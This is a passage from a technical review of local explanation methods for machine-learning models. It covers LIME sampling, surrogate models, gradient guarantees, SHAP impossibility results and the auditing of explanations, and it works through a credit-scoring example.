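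The other two diagnostics used the Adult data set, a collection of US census records. To test validity, Burger used five numerical features, including age, weekly hours, capital gains and capital losses. The 250 people to explain came from ten random splits of the data, 25 from each, and each sampling method generated 5,000 variants of each person. Independent Gaussian noise broke a physical constraint in 72.9% of the variants. Noise with the same covariance as the data did so in 73.2%, and resampling real records did so in none.

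Most violations were negative capital gains or losses. If a person has neither, symmetric noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three quarters of samples when the noise in the two is independent. Matching the covariance doesn't prevent this, because it preserves how the inputs vary together but not the limits on their values.

To test sensitivity, Burger explained a random forest trained on six features from the Adult dataset, again for 250 people. Each person's reference surrogate was fitted to 1,500 samples drawn from the 150 nearest training records. Other surrogates were fitted the same way to different samples, and all were tested on the same 50 held-out neighbours.

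| Sampling | Held-out squared error | Shift in coefficients | Top feature changed | Samples flagged as unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second draw of the same records | 0.0064 | 0.019 | 8% | 4% |
| Each feature shuffled separately | 0.0066 | 0.060 | 20% | 5% |
| LIME's own generator | 0.0172 | 0.247 | 90% | 36% |

Shuffling, which breaks the links between features, changed the top feature in a fifth of the explanations, but the held-out error barely changed. The fair baseline is 8%, the share in which the top feature changed by chance alone on the second draw. LIME's own generator did much worse on every measure, but it also samples more widely and from a different population, so the experiment can't show which difference was responsible.

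Two linear surrogates can have different coefficients but the same held-out score. If their coefficients differ by a vector e, their predictions at an offset s differ by e·s, apart from any difference in intercept. When the held-out records hardly vary along e, the test cannot distinguish the two surrogates, even if their explanations look very different.

### Nonlinear surrogates

If a linear surrogate fits badly, a more flexible one may fit better. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos replaced the linear surrogate with a decision tree whose splits they smoothed and tuned by gradient descent. This raised R² from 0.297 to 0.960 on the Californian data. The tree fit best on seven of eight data sets; the exception was Ames Housing, where the linear surrogate scored 0.865 and the tree 0.713. Stability fell on the harder problems, to 0.82 for images of digits.

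In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) fit a sum of hinge functions such as max(0, x − t) to samples drawn directly from the chosen neighbourhood. Across five data sets and three types of classifier, their root-mean-square error was on average 64.8% below LIME's. LEMON, an earlier method that samples in the same way but fits a linear surrogate, had already reduced LIME's error by 47%, so most of the gain came from sampling directly from the neighbourhood.

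Neither paper measures the accuracy of a gradient. Shrestha and colleagues obtain a feature's importance by aggregating the coefficients of its hinge functions, but a plain sum of those coefficients would not give the slope. For example, the function x equals max(0, x) − max(0, −x), whose coefficients add up to zero although the slope is 1 everywhere. To get the local gradient, a user has to differentiate the fitted surrogate at the centre point.

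### Probabilistic guarantees for linear explanations

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) prove a guarantee for a particular kind of linear explanation. They turn every feature into a yes-or-no condition with the value +1 or −1. An explanation is a weight vector w with at most k non-zero entries that reproduces the model's output exactly at the explained input, so that w·x = f(x). Its relevance error measures how far the model's output typically differs from f(x) on random inputs to which w assigns the same value. Minimizing this error directly is computationally intractable for neural networks, but the ordinary squared error of the surrogate limits it:

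relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−β))^k × fidelity error

β controls how closely the random inputs cluster around x. With five non-zero weights, the factor is 32 at β = 0, where each condition flips half the time, and 1.9 at β = 2, where each flips 12% of the time. For the exact version of the paper's method, the number of samples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features and does not depend on β.

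In tests by Koriche and colleagues, LIME's explanations usually failed to reproduce f(x) and had a higher relevance error. But the new weights are not slopes. For example, a model that assigns everyone an 8% interest rate has a slope of zero for every feature, yet the condition w·x = 0.08 forces at least one weight to be non-zero. The guarantee concerns which inputs get similar outputs, so finding rates of change still requires a gradient.

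### Auditing explanations without free queries

Customers who receive explanations can rarely choose their own queries. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor who sees only a random sample of people, with the decision and explanation each one received. It treats an explanation as a simple rule plus the region where the rule is supposed to hold. The auditor wants to know how often the rules fail within their regions.

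The auditor learns about a region only when other people in the sample fall inside it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the sample has to grow almost in inverse proportion to the share of the population in the smallest region, and that a sample of about that order is enough. In their example of how small regions can get, the data lie on three concentric spheres, with the middle sphere in a different class from the other two. With n inputs, any linear rule for a point on the outer sphere either misclassifies at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−n) of the data, which is one person in 4.8 million for 15 inputs. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) adds theoretical support for the view that such audits need more data when regions are small.

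These results do not apply to an auditor with free access to the model, who can query any region, however few people's data fall in it. Checking 100 explanations of a model with 15 inputs by forward differences takes 1,600 queries. Collecting letters from customers will not be enough, so a regulator who wants explanations to be verifiable should ask for query access.

### What an accurate gradient says about other inputs

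Even an exact gradient describes only an infinitesimal neighbourhood. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs at other points that the prediction alone would allow. They prove that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, or any with a gradient of bounded length. Gradients become informative if the model's gradient is also Lipschitz.

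The function f(x) = x + 0.001·sin(5000x) stays within 0.001 of x, but its gradient at zero is 6. That gradient predicts that a step of 0.1 from zero will raise the function by 0.6, when the actual rise is about 0.1. A least-squares fit with radius 0.1 gives a slope of about 1, which is wrong as a derivative but predicts the effect of the step far better.

With a known L, the gradient supports definite conclusions. If the slope in some direction is a, then over a distance t the output changes by at plus or minus at most Lt²/2. The change keeps the sign of a as long as

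t < 2|a| / L

In the credit example, L is 0.004 and the slope for equal increases in income and debt is −0.078. The guarantee therefore extends to a distance of 38.9, which is an increase of 27.5 thousand euros in each. This limit is exact, because increasing both by s thousand euros changes z by −0.11s + 0.004s², which turns positive at s = 27.5.

Günther and colleagues conclude that providers should include information about the model's complexity with an explanation. They also prove that any finite number of gradients remains uninformative about an unrestricted differentiable model. Their definition of "informative" is demanding because it counts only what a user can rule out with certainty. They accept that explanations can still be useful for debugging and exploration, and they consider informativeness necessary but not sufficient for high-stakes use.

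### Why SHAP and integrated gradients can miss local behaviour

Many users choose SHAP or integrated gradients because these methods use the model's behaviour beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the explained input. Both are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline. Both are also linear in the sense that, if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method with these two properties can reliably reveal how a model behaves near the explained input.

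A case with one input shows why. Suppose that income is 10, the baseline is 0, and there are two possible models:

- Model A returns u/2.
- Model B returns 2u up to u = 5 and 15 − u beyond that.

A and B both return 0 at the baseline and 5 at the applicant's income. Completeness therefore requires an attribution of 5 for both, even though more income raises A's output and lowers B's. Their gradients show this difference, since A's is 0.5 and B's is −1.

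The general theorem makes two assumptions. Some of the baseline must lie outside the interval that the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any candidate behaviour inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, a condition that ReLU networks of moderate size meet when the candidate behaviour is itself piecewise linear. Now let the user apply any rule that decides between two local behaviours from the attribution alone. In the worst case over the models,

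specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the rates of correct answers for the two behaviours. A coin flip achieves equality.

Bilodeau and colleagues contrast this with a proposition that the gradient always detects whether a model responds to sufficiently small changes. The proposition can't be right as stated, because it uses one interval width for all differentiable models, and a model can be flat at the point but rise steeply within any given width. Limiting the curvature to L fixes this. The gradient can then distinguish average rates of change above some threshold from rates below half of it, as long as the interval is no wider than the threshold divided by 2L.

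Their experiments tested whether ordinary trained networks avoid the worst case. They used five tabular and three image data sets, with ten networks for each, and tested each method on two questions about single features: would raising the feature increase the output, and does the output respond to it more than usual? They determined the correct answers by querying the networks directly within 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to guessing. A local gradient is therefore also an unreliable way to predict how the output responds when a feature changes by up to 10% of its range.

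The theorem does not show that a particular SHAP value is wrong, and it does not cover models known to be simple. For a linear model with a known baseline, the attributions generally reveal the slopes. The theorem also does not undermine the use of SHAP for its intended purpose, which is to measure how the output differs from the baseline average and divide that difference among the inputs. But a positive SHAP value does not guarantee that increasing the input will raise the output.

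The direct way to test a larger change is to alter the input and query the model. One query is enough to check whether another 5,000 euros of income would reverse a refusal. Ruling out any effect within a range takes more queries. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model whose slope never exceeds 1 and ask whether changes of up to 5% in a feature can move the output by 1%. By their formula, five random queries find such an effect with 92% probability. For ten features that may act together, reaching 90% takes about 20,000 queries, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

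### Offsets that leave the realistic data

A single gradient entry describes the effect of changing one input while the others stay fixed, which may never happen when inputs are closely related. Burger examined this in medical data on breast tumours, where the mean radius and mean perimeter of cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.998. Independent noise put 66% of the samples in regions with hardly any real cases, compared with 12% for noise that preserved the correlation. For radius and texture, which have a correlation of 0.31, the figure was about 7% with both kinds of noise.

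Realistic sampling keeps correlated inputs correlated, which makes their separate effects harder to estimate. For two standardised inputs with correlation ρ, the singular values of a large sample have the ratio √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)). At ρ = 0.998 this is about 32, so noise affects the estimated difference between the radius and perimeter slopes about 32 times as strongly as it affects their sum. The separate slopes depend on how the model treats nuclei that grow in radius but not in perimeter. It is better to report the slope for both inputs rising together, because the data support that estimate.

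Individual entries of the gradient can also be arbitrary. Suppose debt v equalled income u for every real applicant. Adding 10(u − v) to a credit model would then change no real decision, but it would raise the income entry by 10 and lower the debt entry by 10. The slope along the diagonal u = v would be the same for both models. Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for SHAP when the data lie on a diagonal.

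*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) states that if a method queries only inputs that obey the declared rules, two models that agree on those inputs get the same explanation. Restricting queries this way also protects against a provider who adjusts a model's behaviour on impossible inputs to make its explanations look harmless. A security tester may instead want to query inputs that break the rules, since attackers can submit inputs that no honest user would. Burger therefore recommends stating which population the samples should represent before judging whether they are valid.

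### From the model to the world

A perfect score on all these checks would not show that the model is right, as Baehrens and colleagues warn. Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, study prediction errors, such as when a building uses far more energy than a model predicted from the weather. They show that LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients cannot explain the gap between the predicted and observed values. A gradient cannot explain it because the observed value y is fixed, so f(x) − y has the same gradient as f(x), and the explanation would be the same if the prediction had been perfect.

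Causal claims need still more. In the credit model, an extra thousand euros of declared income raises z by 0.07, whether income makes people repay or merely accompanies something else that does. Nor does the entry predict what will happen to an applicant who takes a better-paid job, because other inputs may change as a result. If each extra thousand of income leads this applicant to borrow another 500 euros, the net effect on z is about

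0.07 − 0.5 × 0.18 = −0.02

and the score falls. The gradient supplies the 0.07 and the 0.18. The 0.5 is a fact about the applicant, and no query to the model can reveal it.
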